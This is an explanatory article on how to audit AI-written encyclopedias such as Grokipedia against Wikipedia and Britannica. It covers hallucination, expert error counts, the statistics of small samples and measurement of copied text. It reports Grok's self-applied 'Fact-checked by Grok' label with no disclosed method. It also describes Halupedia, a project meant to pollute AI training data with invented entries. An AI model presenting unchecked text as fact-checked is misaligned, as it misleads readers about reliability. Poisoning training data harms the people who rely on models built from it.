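# Auditing AI-written encyclopedias against Wikipedia and traditional reference works

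## How people and language models write encyclopedias

An encyclopedia is a reference work that summarizes existing knowledge in separate articles, each on one subject. For most of the history of encyclopedias, people wrote every article. In October 2025, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company xAI released Grokipedia, a very large encyclopedia written by a computer program. Its articles look much like Wikipedia's and cover many of the same subjects, so a reader who comes across both may want to know which to trust. One way to find out is an audit, which here means a planned check of a reference work against a stated standard, with a defined sample of articles and a procedure that someone else could repeat.

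How an encyclopedia is written strongly affects what there is to check. Experts can write it under editors' supervision, volunteers can write it in public, or a language model can generate it.

### Experts and volunteers

*Encyclopædia Britannica* first appeared in Edinburgh between 1768 and 1771. Its editors decide which subjects deserve an article, commission specialists to write the major ones, and then check and revise the drafts. Many of the longer articles are signed; Albert Einstein wrote about space-time for the 1926 edition. A reader who doubts a statement in a signed article knows who wrote it but can't see how it was checked, because the drafts and the editors' queries aren't published. The method is also slow and expensive. The last printed edition, from 2010, filled 32 volumes and was far smaller than the online encyclopedias that followed.

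Wikipedia, which began in January 2001, reversed the traditional order of checking before publishing. Anyone may change almost any article, usually under a pseudonym. Most changes appear immediately, and other volunteers check them afterwards. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025), a review for the fact-checking organization PolitiFact, puts the number of contributors worldwide in the hundreds of thousands. Some have extra permissions for dealing with bad behavior, and every article has a public history of its changes. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, operates the site, but volunteers write the articles.

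Wikipedia has three core content rules. Verifiability means that readers must be able to check a statement against a reliable published source, and editors may remove a challenged statement that lacks one. If all the good sources repeat a mistake, Wikipedia will repeat it too until somebody publishes a correction. The ban on original research stops editors from adding their own findings or combining two sources to reach a conclusion that neither contains. An editor who knows from personal experience that the books are wrong cannot say so in an article without a published source. Neutral point of view requires articles to present the significant published views fairly and in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, so a view with only a handful of adherents may get one sentence or no mention.

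All three rules depend on a judgment about which publications are reliable, so a different judgment would lead to a different encyclopedia under the same rules. Much of the quarrel between Wikipedia and its critics is about this judgment.

### What a language model does

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers train it on an immense quantity of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its estimates fit that writing well. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) puts the result in one expression:

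P(token | preceding text)

A language model calculates the probability of a token, meaning a word or part of a word, given all the text before it. To generate text, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and calculates again. It produces an article by repeating this a few thousand times.

That expression contains no term for truth. Models still produce true sentences very often, because people have written the same correct things about well-known subjects many times. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on the use of these models in legal work, explains that the weights hold connections rather than explicit facts or rules, and that word patterns common in the training text tend to shape the output. So a model should do best on subjects that many people have already written about and agreed on. Suppose instead that the subject is a nineteenth-century botanist who appears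 in two parish newsletters, and the model has to continue the sentence "She died in". A year or a town should come next, and the model will rate some years and towns as likelier than others. It can supply one in the same tone as the date of Napoleon's death. Researchers call such fluent invention hallucination.

Models can decline to answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) asked several models questions without giving them outside evidence, and ChatGPT in particular sometimes replied "Unknown". The study discarded those replies but kept the wrong answers, on the ground that a model's weights store its errors as well as its correct knowledge. A model probably has less room to say "Unknown" in an encyclopedia article than in reply to a quiz question, because readers expect a biography to include a birthplace and a career and see a gap as a defect.

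The model would write the botanist's article from its weights alone, which is called using parametric memory. With retrieval, software first searches the web or a chosen collection, then places the passages it finds before the request, as part of the "preceding text". The model still predicts one token after another, but the odds shift towards what the passages contain. Retrieval lets a model write about events later than its training and supplies pages to cite. It also brings in any faults in those pages, and the model may mix what it retrieved with what it learned in training.

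In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that retrieval can make text more factual, but they point out that it also makes it hard to separate what came from the model's memory from what came from the retrieved passages. An auditor then can't easily tell whether a false sentence is a hallucination or a faithful copy of a bad web page, and the two need different remedies.

Errors in a language model's memory are hard to correct. An editor can delete a wrong sentence from Wikipedia, though someone may restore it, but a model's weights contain no such sentence to delete. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), evaluators must test, among other things, whether a piece of stored knowledge can be modified precisely and whether the edit affects related knowledge. The publisher can correct the finished article, but the model may repeat the error the next time it writes on the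 subject.

### Grokipedia

Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia*, counts Grokipedia among the first attempts to make an encyclopedia with a language model. Researchers had already tried this on a small scale with STORM, a 2024 system that writes from web pages and produced hundreds of articles. xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025, and its landing page listed 885,279 articles the next day, according to Michigan Public's *What Wikipedia and Grokipedia are saying about each other* (2025). English Wikipedia then had a little over seven million, after almost 25 years. By August 2026, Grokipedia's own count had passed six million, according to DiResta and Robertson's *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (2026).

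Grok, the language model made by xAI (now called SpaceXAI), writes and maintains Grokipedia's entries, though many began as Wikipedia articles. Readers cannot edit the entries directly, but registered readers can propose changes through a form. Grok is supposed to approve or reject each proposal and make the changes it approves. All editing stopped for several months in 2026 and resumed in September, when version 0.3 came out. *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes that version mainly as a redesign, with a new logo and reworked home and live-edits pages.

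Many Grokipedia articles carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". The label is hard to evaluate because, as Saeed and Razniewski note, Grokipedia discloses no methodology. Outsiders cannot tell what evidence Grok consults or what happens when it finds a problem. The label also means that the same model writes and checks the articles. At Britannica, different people do these two jobs, and Wikipedia's open editing allows different people to do them.

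At a conference in September 2025, Musk said that Grok would take a source such as a Wikipedia page, judge what in it was true, partly true, false or missing, and then "remove the falsehoods, correct the half truths and add the missing context" (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk’s ‘Grokipedia’ cites Wikipedia as a source*). A few days after Grokipedia launched, he said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and add, modify and delete content.

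Grokipedia was meant to correct what Musk regards as a left-wing bias in Wikipedia. He has called Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and an extension of mainstream media propaganda, and has objected to its use of *The New York Times* and NPR as sources. Michigan Public found a more careful version of the complaint in Grokipedia's article on Wikipedia, which says that basing neutrality on approved sources can reinforce "institutional biases in academia and media". Some evidence supports the complaint. Paoli cites a 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which found that Wikipedia articles tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians in more positive language than right-leaning ones. The report called this evidence suggestive, and a difference in tone does not by itself show that the coverage is unfair.

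Musk also made a larger promise, that Grokipedia would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy". Of these, at least breadth and accuracy can be measured.

The Wikimedia Foundation replied that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist", because AI companies rely on knowledge that people created. Its chief product and technology officer told Tuquero that Wikipedia expects others to reuse its content, but objected to Grokipedia's selective use of volunteers' work through "opaque and unaccountable algorithms". In a fuller statement in Futurism's *AI Slopipedia*, a spokesperson named transparent policies and volunteer oversight as Wikipedia's strengths. The foundation is right that Grokipedia depends on Wikipedia, but a revised edition also depends on the original and may still be better or worse than it. Musk's complaint and the foundation's answer could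 both be correct, and neither shows which work a reader should prefer on a given subject.

### Two useful contrasts

Saeed and Razniewski created LLMpedia, a research encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles, by having three families of language models write entirely from memory, without using the web. They published the prompts along with the articles so that anyone can study the results.

LLMpedia's largest run began with a single subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model proposed section headings for him and wrote an article containing links, as on Wikipedia. Software merged duplicate links, the model removed those too general for an article (such as "engineer"), and the remaining links became the next subjects. Repeating this produced just over a million articles from one model. No editor chose the subjects, and nobody confirmed that each of them exists. Saeed and Razniewski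 warn that some may not, so a page in LLMpedia is not evidence that its subject exists.

Halupedia, which Bartłomiej Strama and Tomasz Mamala started in 2026, is a deliberately fictional encyclopedia. A language model makes up each entry when a reader first clicks a link to it, often including false history and citations to scholars who never existed. The project began as a way to pollute the text that AI companies use to train their models. It also shows that headings, footnotes and a sober tone are poor evidence of an encyclopedia's reliability, since a model can easily produce them.

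### What an audit can measure

Most people think first of accuracy, which is whether the statements in an article are true. Auditors cannot look up truth directly, so every accuracy test relies on either an expert reader's judgment or a body of evidence to compare each statement against, and this choice affects the result.

Citation quality includes both source reliability, which is how trustworthy a publication is in general, and citation support, which is whether the cited page contains what the sentence attributes to it. For example, an article may cite a respectable newspaper for a claim the newspaper never printed. A poor blog can still be a good source for what its owner thinks.

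Coverage is the share of subjects, or of important facts about one subject, that a work includes. It conflicts somewhat with accuracy, because writers can lower an encyclopedia's error rate by leaving out obscure or disputed material. A test that samples only the statements on the page will not detect these omissions.

Slant is a systematic tilt towards one side through the choice of facts, sources, wording or emphasis, and it can exist even when every statement is true. In *LLMPEDIA*, the companion paper that presents the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had one model write an article on the Malay people three times, under instructions to take a left-leaning, a neutral scientific or a conservative editorial line. All three versions contain the same basic facts about Austronesian origins, the sultanates of Malacca and Aceh, and contact with the Dutch East India Company. The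 left-leaning version had 13 words from a list typical of that outlook, such as "kinship" and "customary law", against 2 in the neutral version, while the conservative version emphasised trade and religion. These words are mild, and counting them cannot show whether readers would form different opinions. But factual precision did not change, so an accuracy score would not distinguish the three articles, and Saeed and Razniewski state that their score does not measure neutrality, completeness or omission.

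Copying, editorial control and reuse by other AI systems are conditions under which an encyclopedia exists. They do not in themselves make an article good or bad, but they affect what a measurement means. If a Grokipedia article repeats Wikipedia almost word for word, comparing the two mostly tests Wikipedia against itself. Editorial control determines who can impose instructions like those in the Malay example, whether readers can see that someone has done so, and whether an error that an auditor reports will ever be corrected. Reuse matters because chatbots draw on encyclopedias for their answers and developers train new models on them, so a mistake can reach many people who never read the article. If a web page takes a false claim from Grokipedia and an auditor later finds that page while checking the claim, the claim will seem to have independent support. This circular sourcing can mislead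 a human checker as easily as a machine.

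## Accuracy judged by expert readers

An obvious way to test an encyclopedia is to ask an expert to find the errors in an article. The number they find depends on what they count as an error. The simplest kind is a false statement, such as a wrong date of birth. A misleading statement can be literally true but leave a false impression, as when an article introduces a novelist as "a convicted offender" because of one speeding fine. An omission leaves out a fact the reader needed.

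Experts can usually confirm that a statement is false by looking it up. Omissions are harder to judge, because the expert has to decide what the article should have contained, which depends on its length and intended readers. Much of the argument over the best-known expert comparison was about what the articles should have contained.

### The 2005 Nature comparison

The science journal Nature published that comparison in December 2005, in a news report by Jim Giles titled "Internet encyclopaedias go head to head". Wikipedia was nearly five years old, and one of its articles had falsely suggested that a former assistant to Robert Kennedy might have been involved in his assassination. Nature wanted to know whether such cases were typical.

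The journal's reporters chose the subjects, and Wikipedia's external peer review page reproduces the journal's account of the process. Each reporter listed 10 to 15 scientific terms from their usual beat before looking at either encyclopedia. They then dropped any subject that Britannica lacked (Wikipedia covered every subject listed) and any pair of articles with vastly different lengths. This selection made the pairs comparable, but it limited the test to scientific subjects that a reporter would think of and Britannica would include, so the test couldn't reveal much about Wikipedia's articles on pop singers or small towns.

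The reporters sent each of 50 pairs of articles to an expert on the subject, without saying which article came from which encyclopedia. This blinding keeps a reviewer's opinion of Wikipedia or Britannica from affecting the marking. Reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 of them returned usable reviews. The news staff then counted the problems reported in each review. They ignored omissions that they thought only a specialist would mind, and ignored clumsy phrasing unless it seriously hindered understanding.

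Reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight were serious, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, four in each encyclopedia. They found no errors in four Wikipedia articles and two Britannica articles. The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), a report in the Wikipedia volunteers' own newspaper, reports that Britannica had fewer errors in 22 pairs of articles and Wikipedia in 10, with 10 ties.

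The worst article was Wikipedia's on Dmitry Mendeleev, the Russian chemist who helped create the periodic table. Michael Gordin, a Princeton historian who had written a book about Mendeleev, found 19 errors in it and 8 in Britannica's. The errors ranged from a mistake about Mendeleev's birth order to a wrong account of how his work related to that of the British chemist John Dalton.

The same error counts are consistent with both Nature's summary that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica and Britannica's point that Wikipedia had a third more errors.

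### Why 42 pairs leave a wide margin

Neither description accounts for chance. A different set of 42 subjects would have given a different result, and the spread among the pairs roughly indicates how different it might have been.

Take Britannica's errors from Wikipedia's in each pair. The answers run from 11 (Mendeleev) down to −5 (the article on quarks, where Wikipedia had no errors and Britannica five). Their average is 39/42, or 0.93 extra errors per Wikipedia article, and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they scatter, is about 2.9. The uncertainty in the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

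2.9 / √42 ≈ 0.45

Doubling the standard error gives the usual 95% margin, about 0.90, so the data are consistent with a true gap of 0.03 to 1.83 errors per article. That only just passes the usual statistical test. Without the Mendeleev pair, it fails, because the average gap falls to 0.68 and the margin is 0.77, so the range includes zero. Britannica was probably more accurate on these subjects, but the statistical significance of the result depends on one chemist's biography.

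Because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, halving it would have taken 168 pairs of articles. There were too few serious errors to support any ranking. Even if one encyclopedia made serious errors at twice the rate of the other, there would be about a one-in-four chance that it accounted for no more than four of the eight. These calculations also treat the 42 subjects as a random sample of scientific topics, which they were not.

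Giving both articles on a subject to the same reviewer helped the comparison. Reagle, in *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, noticed that subjects with many errors in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other (a correlation of 0.574, out of a maximum of 1). The article on the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many animal groups about 540 million years ago, had 11 errors in Wikipedia and 10 in Britannica. The subject may be hard to write about, or its reviewer may have been picky. With one reviewer per subject, we can't tell which, but subtracting one error count from the other mostly removes either effect.

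### Britannica's objections and Nature's replies

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) disputed dozens of individual errors and demanded a full retraction. Nature (2006) refused in a short statement that March, and replied in more detail after Britannica bought newspaper advertisements attacking the study.

Britannica complained that some of the text was not from its main encyclopedia. The articles on Dolly the sheep and the scientist Stephen Wolfram came from old yearbooks, whose authors have more freedom to express opinions, and the ethanol article came from an encyclopedia for students. Nature answered that it meant to compare the two websites, and that people who search Britannica's site get results from all these publications. Britannica itself asked readers to cite the yearbook as "Encyclopaedia Britannica Online". Nature's answer is reasonable if the aim is to judge what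 readers of the site would find, but the quality of the encyclopedia is a different question.

Reviewers also saw excerpts. The expert on lipids (fats and related substances) received the 350-word introduction to Britannica's 6,000-word article and found three errors in it and none in Wikipedia's article. Britannica said its full article covered the matters that this reviewer had listed as missing. Nature replied that both encyclopedias often have a summary page with links to details, that it had used excerpts from both, and that it had taken care not to count omissions that would be expected in any summary. Outsiders couldn't check how well it had done this because Nature released its list of errors and the articles it had sent out, but withheld the full reviews to protect the reviewers' confidentiality.

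Nature's staff had combined some texts before review. For the aldol reaction, a way of joining carbon compounds, they merged passages from two Britannica articles and, according to Britannica, added a linking clause of their own. The reviewer found four errors in the result. Nature said that merging articles made Britannica less likely to lose marks for omissions, and that an error counted whichever article it came from. It conceded that the aldol text may have confused the reviewer, but noted that two of the four points were plain errors of fact. Blinding guards against a reviewer's prejudice, but it can't correct for a text that the organizers spoiled before the reviewer saw it. The merging that Nature described involved only Britannica's entries.

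Britannica also objected that many "omissions" were editorial decisions. One reviewer wanted the chemical equation for the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia, but Britannica thought a description in words was enough for a general reader. Another wanted the article on the Nobel Prize to mention that Carl von Ossietzky received the 1935 Peace Prize in 1936, a fact Britannica had put in its biography of him. Nature replied that it had already discarded the omissions that mattered only to specialists. Britannica's argument is stronger, at least in these two cases. A fact given in a linked article is hardly missing from an encyclopedia, and a reviewer who sees only one article can't know it is there.

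The broadest objection was that Nature had not checked its reviewers' criticisms. One reviewer said that Britannica had misspelled the name of the Italian town of Crotone, but Britannica had used the standard spelling. Nature admitted that it had not verified the criticisms and that some were probably wrong. But it argued that these mistakes would have hurt both encyclopedias equally, because the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia each article came from.

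If reviewers wrongly marked the same number of errors in each encyclopedia, correcting the totals would leave the gap unchanged but alter the ratio. Suppose they wrongly marked 30 points in each. Wikipedia's true total would be 132 instead of 162, and Britannica's would be 93 instead of 123. The gap would still be 39, but Wikipedia would have 42% more errors instead of 32% more. Careless reviewing of this kind makes the two works look more alike than they are, so Britannica could have argued that Nature had understated its lead. But it would be wrong to subtract the errors that Britannica disputed, which were fewer than half of its 123, unless someone had first challenged Wikipedia's 162 with the same determination.

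The reviewer of the Mendeleev articles, for example, said that Mendeleev was the 13th child in his family, while Britannica had called him the 17th. Britannica objected that he might have been the 13th or the 14th, and Nature replied that 17th was wrong in either case. Nature's original report had also listed "14th child" as an error, which must have been Wikipedia's. If Britannica's objection was right, Wikipedia's figure might not have been an error.

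Britannica's complaint that Nature had treated trivial and serious errors alike was weaker, because Nature had reported the number of serious ones separately. The objections are good reasons to distrust the exact totals, but not the finding that experts could identify several faults in a typical science article from either encyclopedia. Britannica said it had corrected the genuine errors.

### Errors per article and errors per word

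A long article has more room for mistakes, so it may seem fairer to count errors per thousand words. Wikipedia's editors tried this for all 42 pairs. Their word counts come to 22,733 for Britannica and 45,254 for Wikipedia, which gives

- Britannica: 123 / 22.7 ≈ 5.4 errors per 1,000 words
- Wikipedia: 162 / 45.3 ≈ 3.6 errors per 1,000 words

and reverses the ranking. However, the editors counted words in the articles as they stood online in December 2005, not in the texts that the reviewers had received weeks before. Nature said that it had chosen articles of roughly equal length and sometimes trimmed them. On West Nile virus, Wikipedia's article was about five times as long as Britannica's, and the editor who proposed the word count told his colleagues that he was mystified.

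Even with the right texts, dividing by length makes sense only for some kinds of error. Five false statements in 5,000 words are better than five in 1,000. One contributor to the editors' discussion pointed out that nearly the opposite is true of omissions, since a gap in a 5,000-word article is harder to excuse than the same gap in a short one. Nature's totals combine false statements and omissions, so a single error rate calculated from them means little. Padding also lowers the rate without correcting any errors.

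### Counting omissions separately

Later researchers, especially in medicine, measured accuracy and completeness separately. Heilman, Kemmann and colleagues (2011) surveyed studies of Wikipedia's medical articles and concluded that the articles contained few factual errors but often lacked depth. They were doctors and others who edit those articles, so they had an interest in the result, but not all the studies they summarize were flattering. In one, Wikipedia had answers to 40% of a set of questions about drugs, compared with 82.5% for a professional database.

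In 2012 Epic, a British e-learning company, and the University of Oxford ran a pilot in which experts compared Wikipedia with other encyclopedias in several languages. Each language needs its own reviewers and rival encyclopedia, so a good score in one may only mean that the rival was weaker there.

A larger study used textbooks as its standard instead of an individual expert's opinion. For *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (2014), Kräenbring, Monzon Penza and colleagues randomly picked 100 of the 300 drugs taught to medical students in Munich. They took statements about each drug's uses, action, side effects, contraindications and passage through the body from two standard German textbooks, kept only the statements that appeared in both, and looked for them in the German Wikipedia.

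Accuracy was 99.7% and completeness 83.8%. The researchers can't have calculated accuracy as the paper defines it, which is Wikipedia's correct statements divided by all the statements in the textbook overlap. Statements missing from Wikipedia would lower that score, so it could not exceed 83.8%. The 99.7% makes sense as the share of Wikipedia's included statements that were correct. Completeness was lowest, at 68%, for information on how the body absorbs and removes a drug. A smaller check of 50 drugs in the English Wikipedia, against English-language textbooks, found similar accuracy and 93.1% completeness.

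The researchers then asked six pharmacology lecturers whether the 224 missing statements mattered for students. A statement counted as relevant if at least five lecturers agreed, and 84 met that threshold. If the other 140 are not counted as omissions, completeness rises to 93.9%. So about ten percentage points of the result depended on who decided what an article ought to contain, the same issue Britannica had disputed with Nature.

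The study checked only for facts that both textbooks contained, and the German textbooks shared just 55% of their material. If a Wikipedia article had invented a side effect that neither book mentioned, this method would have missed it. That limitation matters a good deal for AI-written text, because a work that got the standard facts right but added plausible inventions could also score 99.7%.

Hunter, Lee and Persaud (2018), in *A comparison of the content and primary literature support*, compared Wikipedia with Lexicomp, a paid database for health professionals, on five common drugs. Lexicomp had information in 76 of the 80 places they checked, and Wikipedia in 34. Part of the difference arises because Wikipedia's style manual discourages detailed doses. Without the dosing categories, Lexicomp had information in 44 of 45 places and Wikipedia in 27.

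Hunter and colleagues then searched medical journals for evidence of each side effect that only Lexicomp or only Wikipedia listed. They found it for 191 of the 302 that only Lexicomp had, and for all seven that only Wikipedia had. Seven is a small sample. Even if a third of such claims in a work lacked support, a test of seven would find support for all of them about one time in seventeen. Lexicomp's unsupported side effects were not necessarily false. Most of those the researchers followed up appeared in a US government database of reported reactions, although anyone can submit a report and a report does not prove that the drug caused the reaction. A single medical student did most of the checking, which the researchers list among the study's main limitations.

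*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that repetitions of Nature's study with larger samples suggest Wikipedia has typically come to surpass general encyclopedias such as Britannica. It also warns that quality depends on more than the number of factual errors, and that Wikipedia treats many topics superficially.

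### An expert on himself

In Grokipedia's first year, several people checked its articles on subjects they knew well. The most detailed check is by Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University. For *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) looked himself up and found two articles.

One of them merged Adair with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. In this version, he spent 19 years in the minor leagues, briefly managed the Chicago White Sox in 1970, and then went to college, founded PolitiFact and won a Pulitzer Prize. Adair gave up counting the errors. It isn't clear how he could have counted them, since a single mistake about identity had made dozens of sentences false. Many of those sentences are presumably true of one man or the other, so someone checking them one at a time might pass most of them.

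The other article, "Bill Adair (journalist)", was about the right man. It was 5,600 words long and labeled "fact-checked by Grok", but Adair found 32 errors in it. He classed only seven as hallucinations, including an award from Manhattan College and a claim that PolitiFact started by checking a mayoral race in Tampa. Preventing every hallucination would still have left the other 25 errors in place. Adair also found the article badly written and repetitive, with eight explanations of PolitiFact's rating scale.

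Adair found no errors in Wikipedia's 700-word article about him, but he complained that it dwelt on trivial events, gave too little weight to larger ones and contained no criticism of his work. He thought Grokipedia did better in some of these respects. It had found details in obscure online sources, added context that Wikipedia often lacks, and could supply balance where an article needed it. He suggested that Wikipedia's editors learn from this. His count of zero errors for Wikipedia therefore covers only false statements. A reviewer working under Nature's rules might have marked the missing criticism as an omission, which would have raised the count above zero.

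### What 32 and zero amount to

The 32 errors in 5,600 words amount to 5.7 per 1,000 words. The rate found for Wikipedia was 0, but the sample of 700 words is too small to show that its true rate is 0.

There is a simple way to find how high the true rate could be. Suppose that each word has a small chance *p* of introducing an error. The chance of reading *n* words and meeting none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

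If *p* is the error rate per word, the chance of finding no errors in *n* words falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* words without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. For 700 words, that is 3/700, or about 4.3 errors per 1,000 words.

That is slightly below Grokipedia's 5.7. A 700-word passage with Grokipedia's error rate would contain four errors on average, and would contain none only about 2% of the time, so the difference between the two articles is unlikely to be luck. But this calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and those in the baseball article did not. It also compares only two articles, and is not evidence about the millions of others in either work.

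Grokipedia's 5.7 and Britannica's 5.4 in 2005 don't show that the two are equally accurate. Nature's reviewers counted omissions and read articles about science, not about themselves, and the word counts may come from different texts.

### One reader who knows the source

Adair is an unusually good judge of some statements about himself. He knows that he is 5 feet 8 inches tall and never managed the White Sox. Like anyone reading about himself, he is a less reliable judge of whether an article gives his career the right emphasis or criticizes him fairly. He also knew which encyclopedia he was reading, and blinding was impossible because he could hardly have missed the label or the length. A reader who expects mistakes from Grokipedia will probably look harder for them there, and may count a doubtful phrase as an error that he would have let pass in Wikipedia.

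Other readers' findings varied widely. In *Grokipedia’s Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), Savage, a reporter for *The New York Times*, found that the basic facts of his life were right but that Grok had added false claims with a conservative slant. The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* counted at least ten errors in the article on Cornell University. In *Analyzing the Mistakes in Grokipedia's Entry for Alliterative Verse* (2025), a specialist in the form's modern revival found every quotation from Tolkien, Lewis and Auden accurate. He saw no outright hallucinations, but he called the entry "dangerously almost accurate" because it had subtle errors that a lay reader would not notice.

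These checks show that Grokipedia contains serious errors and that some entries are mostly sound, but they can't establish how common either is. People choose to look up themselves or their own specialty, and are probably more likely to write about it when they find something to complain about. In his piece *Grokipedia*, Larry Sanger read the entry on himself and proposed to treat it as fairly representative. But because he helped found Wikipedia and is now one of its critics, Grok had far more published material about him than it would for most people.

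A second reader would help, because two experts often disagree about what is an error. Researchers usually measure their agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance is important when errors are rare. If two experts read the same 100 sentences and each marks five as wrong, but only two of those sentences are the same, they agree on 94 of the 100. Two people marking five sentences each at random would agree on about 90.5, so kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.37. An auditor who relied on either expert alone would have missed three sentences that the other thought wrong. Nature used one reviewer per subject and Adair worked alone, so nobody can calculate kappa for either.

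### The missing blinded comparison

Nobody seems to have published a blinded expert comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia or Britannica. The large studies of Grokipedia measure things other than accuracy. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compares its wording and citations with Wikipedia's, and *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* covers similarity, length, readability and references.

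The amount of reading required is probably one reason. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* covers 17,790 pairs, in which the average Grokipedia article has 7,662 words and its Wikipedia counterpart 6,280. An expert would have to read about 14,000 words to judge an average pair. Repeating Nature's comparison with 42 pairs of this length and two experts for each would take about 1.2 million words of careful reading.

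Concealing the source would also be difficult. Removing the logo wouldn't hide Grokipedia's style, which Sanger describes as recognizably that of a language model. But specialists do not always recognize such text. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, doctors rated answers about inflammatory bowel disease written by people or by ChatGPT, and guessed who had written each one. Experts in the disease correctly identified 34% of ChatGPT's answers, and other clinicians 31%. An encyclopedia article is presumably much longer than those answers, so a reader has more chances to notice its style. The organizers of a Grokipedia comparison could ask each reviewer for the same guess after marking, then check whether those who guessed correctly had marked more harshly.

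## How much of the text is copied, and which version is being tested

Before comparing an AI-written encyclopedia with Wikipedia, an auditor has to find out where its text came from. Suppose Grokipedia had copied the 2005 Wikipedia article on Mendeleev, in which Nature's reviewer found 19 errors. An expert comparing the two articles would find the same 19 errors in each and rate them equal. That rating would be fair to the articles, but it wouldn't measure how well a language model writes.

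The origin of the text also helps explain errors. Adair writes that both of Grokipedia's Bill Adair articles borrow heavily from Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's article about him had no errors, so the ones he found in Grokipedia's presumably came from whatever Grok changed or added. Alternatively, volunteers may have corrected Wikipedia's article after Grok copied it, which an auditor could check in Wikipedia's public history.

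### How to measure copying

Triedman and Mantzarlis made the largest comparison of Grokipedia's text with Wikipedia's. Between 28 and 30 October 2025, just after Grokipedia launched, they downloaded 883,858 of its articles, 99.8% of the total. They matched these by exact title to a complete copy of English Wikipedia dated 28 October. Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplied that copy, though according to the paper he did this work independently.

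Their software cut each article into 250-token chunks, each sharing 100 tokens with the next, so a 1,000-token article gives six chunks. Because of the overlap, a short sentence cut off at the end of one chunk appears whole in the next.

A small model from Google, EmbeddingGemma, then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents what the text is about. Passages with similar content get lists that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

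cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so that only direction counts. Suppose that embeddings had just three numbers, and that a Wikipedia chunk is (3, 4, 0), a Grokipedia chunk is (4, 3, 0) and a chunk on some other matter is (0, 3, 4). Each list has length 5, which gives

- Wikipedia and Grokipedia: (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96
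- Wikipedia and the other matter: (0 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.48

Identical passages score 1.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared every Wikipedia chunk with every chunk of the matching Grokipedia article and used the closest matches, so moving a paragraph did not count as a change. They do not specify whether they averaged an article's scores over Wikipedia's chunks or Grokipedia's. If they used Wikipedia's, Grok could add ten invented paragraphs without lowering the score. Additions were common, since about 96% of Grokipedia's articles had at least as many chunks as Wikipedia's.

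### What the Wikipedia footer shows

Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse its text if they give credit and publish the result under the same license. At launch, 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a footer stating that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Articles with the footer had a mean similarity to Wikipedia of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest.

The score of 0.77 is hard to interpret because two people writing independently about the same power station would use many of the same names and terms, and their articles would score well above zero. Triedman and Mantzarlis give no score for independently written pairs, such as Wikipedia's and Britannica's articles on the same subjects. Without that baseline, the difference between 0.90 and 0.77 is easier to interpret than either number alone.

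The footer is an imperfect guide to copying. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, took it as proof that Grok had left an article unchanged. Bayer and Mitchsavl, in *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a research roundup in the Signpost, point out that this doesn't fit well with an average similarity of 0.90, since unchanged text should score 1. That score is only weak evidence of rewriting, because adding one sentence near the top of an article moves all the later chunk boundaries. But the articles with footers had a public log of Grok's changes to the Wikipedia text, and there would be little need for a log if Grok had made no changes. One article with a footer, on the Canadian actress Ellen David, was among the least similar to its original, and Triedman and Mantzarlis thought Grokipedia's version was easier to read.

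Some articles without the footer contain passages copied word for word. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal did not credit Wikipedia, but its opening sentences were identical to Wikipedia's, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". A shared error is better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two independent writers could easily give the same year but are unlikely to make the same grammatical mistake. However, the paper's appendix prints the passage with "in 1996" in both columns, so anyone relying on the error should check the saved pages. The rest of the passage matches either way. Grokipedia's citations would not have revealed the copying, because only about one in 100,000 pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

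### Which articles Grok rewrote

In a random sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that those in Wikipedia's two highest quality classes were much more likely to lack the footer than short or unfinished ones. Science and technology articles mostly had it, while those on biography, history and politics mostly did not. Hadad and colleagues found that the number of references was the best predictor of whether an article lacked the footer. Grok seems to have rewritten many of the articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had worked hardest on. Audits of rewritten articles therefore compare Grokipedia with better Wikipedia articles than audits of copied ones do.

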